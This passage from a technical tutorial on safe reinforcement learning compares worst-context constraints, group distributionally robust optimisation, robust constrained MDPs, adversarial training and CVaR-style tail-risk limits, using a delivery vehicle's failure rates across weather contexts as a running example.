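where $c$ is the ceiling on the failure rate, 0.005 for the delivery vehicle.

### When it differs from separate limits

If the contexts are known and share the same ceiling, limiting the failure rate in the worst context is equivalent to limiting it in each context. The highest of four failure rates, for instance, is at most 0.005 exactly when all four are.

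If the limits vary between conditions, the engineers would have to constrain the largest excess of the failure rate $q_x$ over its limit $d_x$, so that $\max_x (q_x - d_x) \le 0$, instead of the highest failure rate. Suppose the limit is 0.001 on dry days and 0.01 on rainy nights. A vehicle that fails at a rate of 0.005 on dry days and 0.008 on rainy nights breaks the dry-day limit, although its highest rate is on rainy nights, where it meets the limit.

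The choice also matters when no policy can meet the ceiling. Separate multipliers then grow indefinitely, but the engineers can drop the ceiling and look for the policy with the lowest failure rate in its worst context. If even the most careful driving fails on 3% of rainy-night trips, training aims for 3%, and the operator learns how far that rate is above the ceiling.

If the set of conditions is uncertain, a maximum can cover every mix of weather the fleet might meet, or every level of road grip within a range.

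### Protection against any operational profile

The main training algorithm comes from research on classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train image and text models that also work for rare groups. In one task, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird against a land background. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss under the worst possible mixture of groups, which consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss.

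For the delivery vehicle, a mixture of groups is an operational profile. In the worst profile, every trip takes place on a rainy night, which no real fleet would face.

A less extreme option is to protect against a limited range of profiles. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) does this by limiting how far the groups' shares can move from those in the data. Suppose the operator wants to meet the average budget of 0.001 as long as rainy nights make up no more than 2% of trips, with the extra share coming from dry days. If the other failure rates stay the same, the rainy-night failure rate can be at most about 3.3%, compared with 13% if the share stays at 0.5% and 0.1% if any profile is possible.

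### Two rounds of reweighting

The algorithm gives each context a weight $w_x$ and repeats three steps:

1. Run trips in every context with the current policy and estimate each failure rate $\hat q_x$.
2. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta \hat q_x}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast they change.
3. Update the policy to reduce the weighted cost $\sum_x w_x q_x$.

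Minimising cost alone would teach a vehicle that can decline trips to decline them all. To enforce a ceiling, the engineers keep the reward in the objective and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \Big( \sum_x w_x q_x - c \Big),$$

where the single multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the weighted cost is above the ceiling.

The table shows two rounds for the delivery vehicle, with $\eta = 10$ and equal starting weights of 25%. We assume the first policy update halves the rainy-night failure rate and leaves the other rates unchanged.

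| Context | Failure rate, round 1 | Weight after round 1 | Failure rate, round 2 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.0002 | 17.4% | 0.0002 | 13.2% |
| Dry night | 0.001 | 17.5% | 0.001 | 13.4% |
| Rainy day | 0.004 | 18.0% | 0.004 | 14.3% |
| Rainy night | 0.1 | 47.1% | 0.05 | 59.1% |

In round 1, the rainy-night weight is multiplied by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ before rescaling, and no other weight grows by more than about 4%. In round 2 the factor is only 1.6, because the failure rate has fallen. The weight keeps rising until rainy nights are no worse than the next-worst context. The weight doesn't depend on how common rainy nights are, so they now have 59% of the influence on cost despite making up only 0.5% of real trips.

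The engineers can also use the weights to decide where to run training trips. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, did this with simulated robots learning several tasks at once. They found that collecting more data on the worst tasks was more efficient than sampling all tasks equally and reweighting the results.

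### Gains in the worst group and losses on average

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with fixed weights that give every group equal influence.

| Task | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| | Fixed weights | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.8% |
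| | Fixed weights | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| | Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| | Fixed weights | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed group weights did nearly as well on images but failed on sentence pairs, where the model learned the rare group but did worse on the others.

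On the bird task, the overall error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%, although average accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. If those errors were safety failures, protecting the worst group would have caused many more failures overall. This is another reason to keep the average budget as well as the ceiling.

Improving performance in the worst context doesn't always make it worse in others. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) retrained a traffic-light controller with more weight on the traffic patterns it handled worst. The lowest average speed in any pattern rose by about 38%, and traffic improved in all nine patterns, including one not in the training data. Improvement in every pattern means that the original controller's average was not the best possible.

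Group DRO can also fail because the model memorises its training data. With standard settings, the networks classified almost every training image correctly, even in the worst group, so reweighting had almost no errors left to reduce. On hair colour, worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1% with or without group DRO. The gains in the table required stopping training early or penalising large network parameters. Small groups are easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_x}$ to each group's loss, where $n_x$ is the group's number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on birds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

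A driving policy that repeatedly trains on the same few recorded rainy nights could memorise them too, so the engineers should estimate failure rates on nights they didn't use for training.

### A context that no policy can make safe

Suppose again that the vehicle has to complete every order and can't get below a 3% failure rate on rainy nights. Rainy nights would take up most of the training trips. Once the rainy-night rate reached 3%, the maximum could not fall further, and it would stay at 3% even if the dry-day rate rose to 2.9%. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) notes that a few outlier groups can make the worst-group objective trivial in this way. One of its alternatives averages over several of the worst groups, much as tail-risk measures average over the worst outcomes.

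Using the same cost limit for every task can also make a system useless on hard tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost limit of 20 to six simulated robot tasks that normally have different limits. In the two hardest, pushing an object and pressing buttons, rewards fell to near zero for all four training methods.

The simplest remedy is to exclude the context from both deployment and training. The operator can then minimise the worst failure rate among the remaining contexts.

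If the service has to continue, the engineers can compare each context with what is achievable there. Let $q_x^*$ be the lowest failure rate that any available policy can reach in context $x$. Training then minimises

$$\max_x \big( q_x - q_x^* \big).$$

Suppose the vehicle fails on 3.2% of rainy-night trips and 1% of rainy-day trips, and the lowest achievable rates are 3% and 0.2%. The original objective prioritizes rainy nights, but the new one prioritizes rainy days, where training can still remove 0.8 percentage points. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) uses this kind of comparison with the best achievable result, which group DRO lacks.

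The achievable rate depends on the equipment. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that two groups from the same population can have different lowest achievable losses just because one has more medical test results. Similarly, a vehicle with poor sensors may have a high $q_x^*$ in fog. A gap of zero then means that more training cannot lower the failure rate, which may still be far too high. The operator should use the gap to direct training and compare $q_x$ itself with the ceiling.

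It is hard to know in advance whether a context is hopeless or merely difficult. Corrado and colleagues weighted tasks by the gap between the current reward and a target. When they trained on six simulated robots, their method gave the four-legged Ant 40% to 70% of the training during the first 50 million steps, and Ant learned to walk. Under competing methods, Ant received about 30% and made no progress. The experiments measured reward, not safety, but they are a good reason to try concentrated training before excluding a difficult context.

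The target is also uncertain. Corrado and colleagues usually estimate it from the best reward so far, which can be too low early in training. A task can then look finished when performance on it could still improve.

### When the worst context keeps changing

As in a search for failing subgroups, random error can make an ordinary context look like the worst. Suppose the vehicle's true failure rate is 0.005, the permitted rate, in all four contexts, and each batch contains 250 trips per context. The highest of the four estimated rates will average about 0.01. A multiplier that responds to this maximum will rise as if the vehicle were failing at twice the permitted rate, and the policy will become too cautious.

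If training concentrates on whichever context looks worst, it will keep switching between contexts. In Corrado and colleagues' experiments, one competing method stopped training on each task as soon as the robot had solved it. Performance on that task then collapsed, and the robot had to relearn it.

Their own method changes the weights gradually and penalises weights that are far from equal. It also guarantees every task at least a quarter of an equal share of the training. With four contexts and 1,000 trips per batch, each context would get at least 62 trips.

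The step size also needs tuning. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which applies group reweighting to language models, found that large steps give almost all the weight to a few groups, while small ones leave training close to the ordinary average. Its method tracks each group's difficulty over time instead of relying on the latest batch. For the delivery vehicle, pooling 20 batches would give 5,000 trips per context, and if the true rate were 0.005, the estimate would usually fall between 0.003 and 0.007. However, the older batches would come from earlier versions of the policy.

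### Robust constrained decision processes

So far, the maximum has covered a list of contexts. It can also cover different ways in which the environment might respond to the vehicle's actions. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to keep a safe distance whatever the road conditions, the weather or the state of its components. A robust constrained Markov decision process expresses this as

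$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[C] \le d,$$

where $P$ contains the probabilities with which each action leads to the next state. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every version of $P$ that the designer considers possible. The policy also has to earn the highest possible reward in the worst of these environments.

For the delivery vehicle, $\mathcal{U}$ might contain every level of tyre grip from new tyres on a dry road to worn tyres on a wet one. If the vehicle can't measure grip, it has to drive in a way that is safe at every level. This requires more caution than a limit in each context, since a vehicle that recognises rain only has to slow down when it rains.

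The constraint still averages over starting conditions within each environment. A vehicle could meet it at every level of grip and still fail often on rainy nights. To prevent this, the designer has to take the maximum over contexts as well as environments.

These problems are much harder to solve than ordinary constrained ones. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states, two actions and two possible environments. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always choosing the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Standard training that starts from the worse policy stays close to it, because every small change increases the worst-case cost. The paper also proves that finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard. The 2024 paper had announced the first algorithm guaranteed to find such a policy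 under robust constraints, but an erratum now withdraws that result.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* to show that multipliers can also fail. The best policy that meets the constraint lies between two extreme policies, but reward minus penalty is highest at one of the extremes whatever the multiplier.

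The alternative method trains without multipliers. If the policy violates a constraint in the worst case, training reduces that violation. Otherwise, training increases the worst-case reward, and the method saves the best acceptable policy so far. The guarantee is approximate, and its error grows with the size of the uncertainty set.

In one test, a simulated car had to build up momentum to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. Both this method and a non-robust one worked under normal conditions. When Ma, Chen and colleagues increased gravity by 20%, the car trained with the robust method broke the speed limit much less often than the other car.

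### Adversarial training

When there are too many possible disturbances to list, engineers can train against an adversary that looks for the most damaging one. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker that slightly alters what a robot observes. The alterations are linked from one step to the next and can grow over time, so a series of small errors can steer the robot into danger.

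Their method doesn't train an attacker. It works out which actions the policy might take if its observations were slightly wrong, then assumes the most costly one at each future step:

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q_{\text{worst}}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $s'$ the next state and $\Omega(s')$ the set of actions that the attacker could cause there. Training uses a multiplier to keep this worst-case cost within the limit. Two more constraints make the sequence of rewards harder for the attacker to predict.

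Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a car had to circle a hazard or run between safety boundaries.

| Task | Reward without attack, ordinary training | Reward without attack, TCRL | Cost under linked attack, ordinary training | Cost under linked attack, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 808 | 669 | 75.4 | 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 1,132 | 1,032 | 241.5 | 1.6 |
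| Car, circle | 175 | 161 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Car, run | 814 | 760 | 30.8 | 0.2 |

TCRL greatly reduced the cost under attack in three of the four tasks. It also lowered the reward without an attack by 7% to 17%, a loss the operator would bear on every trip, even when nothing goes wrong. In the car-circle task, the reward fell by 8% and the cost under attack hardly changed.

Most of the safety gain came from the worst-case cost estimate. In the ball-run task, removing it raised the cost from 1.6 to 27.6, while removing the reward constraints raised it to 2.7.

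### Conditions missing from training

A worst-case guarantee covers only the contexts, environments or attacks that the designer included. TCRL did best against attacks linked across steps, but a method trained against an attacker that maximises cost at each step separately had lower costs than TCRL against that attacker in all four tasks.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust training methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. An operator who buys a system described as "robust to sensor noise" should still test it with sensor noise.

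The size of the disturbance in the test matters too. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated running robot with disturbances of strength 2.0 and tested it at 1.5. The policy received less reward during training, but in the test it kept its highest single-step cost within the limit and received more reward than the methods it was compared with. The result supports training under harsher conditions than expected in use, but doesn't show what happens when conditions are worse than in training.

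Varying the simulator isn't enough, because training still averages over the variations. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this common practice can lead to unsafe behaviour. It tightens the safety constraint to account for uncertainty about how the simulator differs from reality, and reports that the resulting policies were safe on two real robots.

### Choosing between this and separate limits

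Separate limits are usually better for a short list of contexts that the vehicle can recognise. The operator can set a stricter limit where failures do more harm and a looser one where the task is harder. Each multiplier also shows how much reward is given up for safety in its own context, which cannot be seen from a shared maximum. If one limit cannot be met, the operator can deal with that context without weakening the limits elsewhere.

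Worst-context training is more useful when conditions vary continuously or the vehicle can't observe them, as with tyre grip. It also suits an operator entering a city with an unknown mix of weather who wants the same limit everywhere. When no policy meets the limits, minimising the worst rate shows how much safer the current equipment could become, before the operator decides whether to improve the sensors or withdraw the service.

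Engineers can also combine the two by keeping a separate limit for each context and using reweighting only to decide how often to train in each one. Rainy nights then get more training trips while they are far above their limit, but training still penalizes unsafe driving on dry days, even if another context's limit can't be met.

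## Constraining tail risk

Per-context limits and worst-context constraints require the operator to describe the conditions of each episode. Tail-risk constraints need only each episode's cost, because they limit the cost of the worst episodes regardless of what caused them. They are a popular alternative to average budgets, but when each episode's cost is either 0 or 1, they are equivalent to average budgets unless the engineers also take the contexts into account.

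### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The tail fraction $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that counts as the worst. Value at risk (VaR), a measure from finance, is the lowest cost that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{\eta : \Pr(C > \eta) \le \alpha\}.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$:

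$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at position $u$ when episodes are sorted from cheapest to most costly.

Suppose 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing, six cost 20 and four cost 70. The average is 4. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the VaR is 20, since only four episodes cost more. The worst five episodes are the four that cost 70 and one that costs 20, so the CVaR is 60. If the four worst episodes cost 700 each, the VaR would still be 20, but the CVaR would rise to 564.

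A VaR limit restricts how often episodes exceed a given cost, and a CVaR limit also restricts how far they exceed it. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the VaR limit with the same cost threshold and confidence level.

For training, it helps to write CVaR as a minimum:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

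An algorithm can adjust the threshold $\eta$ together with the policy. Then only episodes whose cost exceeds $\eta$ affect how the policy learns to reduce cost.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

The best-known method for enforcing a CVaR limit in deep reinforcement learning is probably Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*. It extends soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it many times. It works as follows:

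1. The learner acts and stores each state, action, reward and cost.
2. From the stored data, neural networks called critics estimate the future reward from each state and action, along with the mean $Q$ and variance $V$ of the future cost.
3. The learner assumes that future cost follows a normal distribution, which gives a simple formula for its CVaR:

$$\Gamma = Q + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V},$$

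where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

4. The policy learns to maximise reward minus $\lambda\,\Gamma$.
5. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average of $\Gamma$ over stored states is above the limit, and falls while it is below.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor in front of $\sqrt{V}$ is about 1.75. If the expected future cost is 10 with a standard deviation of 10, $\Gamma$ is 27.5. With a limit of 15, these values satisfy an ordinary constraint on expected cost but violate the CVaR constraint.

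Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal past hazards, with a cost limit of 15. They ran each final policy 300 times.

| Training | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR limit, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR limit, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
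| CVaR limit, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on mean cost lowered the mean but led to higher tail costs than training with no constraint. With the CVaR limit at $\alpha = 0.1$, costs in the worst tenth of runs stayed within 15, but reward fell.

The table also shows how close a CVaR limit can be to a strict average limit. Under the limit on mean cost, a tenth of 141.8 is 14.2, almost the whole mean of 14.3, so nearly all of the cost came from the worst tenth of runs. The same is true of the policy in the last row. In general, if no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes cost anything,

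$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

Requiring a CVaR of at most 15 at $\alpha = 0.1$ is then the same as requiring a mean of at most 1.5. The experiment doesn't include a policy trained with a mean limit of 1.5, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from constraining the tail.

Later researchers have worked on three weaknesses of the method. The normal distribution often fits future cost poorly, so Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, also estimate the quantiles of that cost directly. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the multiplier depends on the critic's own estimate of risk, so a critic that underestimates the tail early in training leaves the penalty too weak. Risk-averse learners can also explore too little to find good behaviour. *Optimistic Exploration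 for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate data-collection policy that favours actions that might have high reward and low cost.

### Quantile and extreme-value constraints

If an engineer has 100 episodes and wants the cost that only 1% exceed, the estimate depends on the one or two most costly episodes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses more of the data by fitting a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to every episode whose cost is above average. Under suitable conditions, the costs above a high enough threshold approximately follow this curve. If a share $s$ of episodes exceed the threshold $t$, the cost that only a fraction $\alpha$ exceed is about

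$$t + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{s}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right],$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ how slowly it thins out. Suppose the threshold is 10, 40% of episodes exceed it, and the fit gives $\sigma = 8$ and $\xi = 0.2$. The cost that 1% of episodes exceed is then about 54. With $\xi = 0.4$ it would be about 77, so the estimate depends heavily on a good fit.

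In tests on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, the extreme-value method brought its cost within the limit and kept it there for the rest of training. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic far exceeded the limit on two tasks: driving a car in circles and running at limited speed. In one task, the extreme-value method worked with only ten samples for the fit. However, the training curves show average cost, so they don't show what share of episodes exceeded the limit.

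Tangri and Calliess assume no particular shape for the distribution. They constrain the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a limit $\ell$, using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu < \ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Pr(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

If the mean is 50 and the limit is 150, a standard deviation of at most about 14.3 guarantees that no more than 2% of episodes reach the limit. The table compares the proposed method, Canary, with two others on three simulated tasks. In each task, at most 2% of episodes were allowed to exceed the cost limit.

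| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Training runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR constraint | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | Direct count of episodes over the limit | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Robot among hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR constraint | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | Direct count | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
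| Crossing an icy lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR constraint | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | Direct count | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary met the target most reliably, but it had the lowest reward of the three methods in every task. On the four-legged robot, its violation rate was a tenth of the permitted rate, and its reward was 60% lower than that of the method that counted violations directly. Canary is this conservative because its bound has to hold for every possible distribution.

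Assuming that costs follow a normal distribution can greatly underestimate the risk of a violation. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of Canary's costs on the four-legged robot would predict about one violation in a billion episodes. The actual rate was about two million times higher.

### When training can control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming looked at whether these constraints work on harder tasks. They called a policy "tail-safe" if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes was within the budget of 25. On three tasks in which a robot had to move among many hazards, five standard algorithms produced no tail-safe policies. The policies' worst 10% of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, but one averaged 19 across all episodes and 139 across its worst 10%.

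Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, two of which targeted CVaR directly, in 38 training runs. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped earning reward, but the tail stayed far above the budget.

Results were much better on tasks that limited a robot's running speed. A learner with a CVaR penalty was tail-safe in every training run on three of four such tasks. But a version that penalised mean cost was also tail-safe on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Standard methods with a lower average budget were tail-safe too, in single runs. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic was tail-safe on two of the four tasks.

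Their explanation is that training can control the tail only if safe, high-reward episodes are common. A runner can stay below the speed limit and still get a high reward, but on one of the hazard tasks, only 7% of episodes were both safe and rewarding. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the two groups of tasks differ in many other ways. It suggests that an operator should first check whether a safe and useful way to drive exists, because a different risk measure won't create one.

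### Why a pooled tail can't locate risk

All of these methods can reveal that a few episodes are much worse than the rest. The delivery vehicle's problem is instead where its failures happen, since they all have a cost of 1.

With 0-or-1 costs and a failure rate of $q$, sorting the episodes puts a share $1-q$ of zeros first and a share $q$ of ones last. If $q$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains every failure and some successful trips. If $q$ is above $\alpha$, it contains only failures. Therefore

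$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{q}{\alpha}\right).$$

The delivery vehicle has a failure rate of 0.00085, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 0.085. A second vehicle that failed on 0.00085 of trips in every context, including rainy nights, would have the same CVaR at every $\alpha$, although its rainy-night customers would be more than 100 times safer.

A 0-or-1 cost has only two possible values, so $q$ determines its whole distribution. Any risk measure calculated from the distribution of pooled costs alone, called a law-invariant measure, must therefore be the same for both vehicles. This includes the variance, VaR, CVaR, Cantelli's bound and any quantile from a fitted tail. It also includes the spectral risk measures that Chittepu and colleagues use, which are weighted averages of the sorted costs with more weight on the highest.

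A CVaR limit below 1 is then equivalent to an average budget. For example, requiring a CVaR of at most 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.01$ means requiring $q \le 0.001$, which is the original budget. Training under either constraint leads to the same policy, which accepts every rainy-night trip.

A low enough pooled limit protects rainy nights because it allows almost no failures in any condition. With a CVaR limit of 0.005 at $\alpha = 0.01$, the fleet could have at most five failures in 100,000 trips, and the rainy-night failure rate could be at most 1%. But the second vehicle, which meets a ceiling of 0.005 in every context, would exceed this pooled limit by a factor of 17.

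Yang and colleagues define CVaR as the average cost of episodes at or above the VaR, which is correct when costs vary smoothly. For the delivery vehicle, the VaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is zero and no trip has a negative cost, so their definition would include every trip and give the ordinary average of 0.00085. Tetteh and Fleming use the integral definition because it handles cases where many episodes have a cost equal to the VaR.

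### Costs that vary in size

Recording severity helps if failures in rare contexts are also worse. Suppose a rainy-night failure costs 10 and any other failure costs 1. At $\alpha = 0.0005$, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 50 of every 100,000 trips. For the original vehicle, these are exactly its rainy-night failures, so its CVaR is 10. The second vehicle has a CVaR of about 1.1.

The average would also show this difference, because the original vehicle's mean cost rises to 0.00535, more than five times the budget. At $\alpha = 0.01$, CVaR is only the average multiplied by 100. CVaR adds information only when $\alpha$ is smaller than the share of trips with any cost.

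If severity is unrelated to context, the two vehicles still have the same cost distribution, so all their pooled risk measures are equal. This would be the case if, for example, one failure in ten had a cost of 10, whatever the weather.

A tail limit can even miss the rare context if failures there are less severe than elsewhere. If the vehicle drives slowly in rain and its rainy-night failures cost only 0.5, the 35 most costly trips in 100,000 all take place in other conditions. A tail limit at $\alpha = 0.00035$ would then not restrict the 50 failures on rainy nights.

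### CVaR over contexts

To include the conditions in the measure, the operator can replace each trip's cost with the failure rate of its context and then calculate CVaR. The worst 1% of trips now consists of the rainy-night trips, which make up 0.5% of the total, and an equal number of rainy-day trips:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.01}(q_X) = \frac{0.005 \times 0.1 + 0.005 \times 0.004}{0.01} = 0.052.$$

For the second vehicle the result is 0.00085, so this measure separates the two by a factor of about 60.

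| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | Pooled CVaR, either vehicle | CVaR over contexts, original vehicle | CVaR over contexts, second vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00085 | 0.00085 | 0.00085 |
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0067 | 0.00085 |
| 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.052 | 0.00085 |
| 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.00085 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.00085 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the measure is the ordinary average, and for small enough $\alpha$ it is the maximum over contexts.

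Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the same measure to find the worst average performance in any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. An equivalent reading is in terms of the operational profile:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(q_X) = \max_w \sum_x w_x\, q_x \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w_x \le \frac{p_x}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_x w_x = 1.$$

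The weights $w_x$ are a new profile in which no context's share has grown by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, rainy nights can grow from 0.5% of trips to 50%. The worst profile is therefore half rainy nights and half rainy days, and its average failure rate is 0.052. If an operator limits this measure to $c$, the average failure rate will stay at or below $c$ under any such change in the mix of trips.

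#### What can still hide

The formula also shows how much protection each context gets. If a context makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of trips, the worst profile could consist of that context alone, so its failure rate can't exceed $c$. If its share is smaller, its weight can be at most $p_x/\alpha$. The other terms in the sum can't be negative, so $(p_x/\alpha)\,q_x \le c$. Together these give

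$$q_x \le c \cdot \max\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha}{p_x}\right).$$

With $c = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the failure rate on rainy nights could be as high as 0.6%, given that the vehicle fails on 0.4% of rainy-day trips. If it never failed on rainy days, the rainy-night rate could reach 1%, twice the ceiling. In fog, which accounts for one trip in 1,000, the failure rate could reach 5%. In a context that accounts for at most one trip in 20,000, it could reach 100%.

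A very rare context can therefore still have a high cost without violating the constraint, as it can under an average budget. The bound on that cost is $\alpha c/p_x$ here, compared with $d/p_x$ for an average budget. With these figures, $\alpha c$ is 0.00005, a twentieth of the original budget of 0.001. Rare contexts also share this allowance, so two foggy conditions can't both use all of it.

Merging contexts lowers the CVaR. If the operator used a single context for rain, with a failure rate of 0.02, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ would be 0.02 instead of 0.052. If every trip were its own context, each failure rate would be 0 or 1, and the CVaR would be the pooled value of 0.085 for the second vehicle as well as the first. The measure locates risk only if the operator defines contexts by conditions and not by outcomes.

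#### Training on the worst contexts

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) applies this idea to robots that must adapt to a range of tasks. It calculates the expected reward in each task and then maximises the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. Training only on those tasks would discard most of the data, so the method learns which tasks have low rewards and samples them more often.

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) predicts which tasks will be difficult before running them. On a simulated running robot whose body mass varied, it improved average reward over the worst 5% of tasks by more than 9% compared with ordinary training, and it earned about 10% more on average than the 2023 method. Both papers measure reward, so they show that training can improve performance in the worst contexts, but not that it can keep failures below a limit.

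### Choosing the tail fraction

Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group that needs protection. In their data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest combination of race and age 50 or over made up 5% of patients, so they chose 5%. For the delivery vehicle, full protection on rainy nights requires an $\alpha$ of 0.005 or less.

The operator can also choose $\alpha$ based on how much the profile might change. If no context's share is likely to grow more than fourfold, $\alpha = 0.25$ is enough. The delivery vehicle's CVaR over contexts is then 0.0028. This is higher than the average of 0.00235 when only rainy nights quadruple, because CVaR also accounts for dry nights and rainy days becoming more common.

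An operator who can't settle on a value for $\alpha$ can instead set an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the vehicle meets it. Li and colleagues call this $\alpha$ a certificate of robustness. If the acceptable rate is 0.005, the original vehicle's certificate is about 13.5%. Any group of contexts that makes up at least that share of trips has an average failure rate of no more than 0.005, but smaller groups may exceed it. The second vehicle meets the acceptable rate however small $\alpha$ is.

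### Why a small tail fraction needs more data

If costs vary in size, a pooled CVaR estimate uses only the most costly episodes. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the average includes ten of 100 episodes, and at $\alpha = 0.001$ the operator needs 10,000 episodes to get ten. Tangri and Calliess show that the variance of the estimate, relative to its size, grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha N)$, where $N$ is the number of episodes. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the training signal can become noisier in the same way.

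Canary is more stable because it uses the mean and variance of all costs, but this helps only if the share of episodes with some cost is larger than $\alpha$. If failures are rare and all other episodes cost zero, Canary's estimates also depend on a handful of failures. When costs are 0 or 1 and $\alpha$ is above the failure rate, the relative error of a pooled CVaR doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The number of observed failures determines that error, as it does the relative error of the average.

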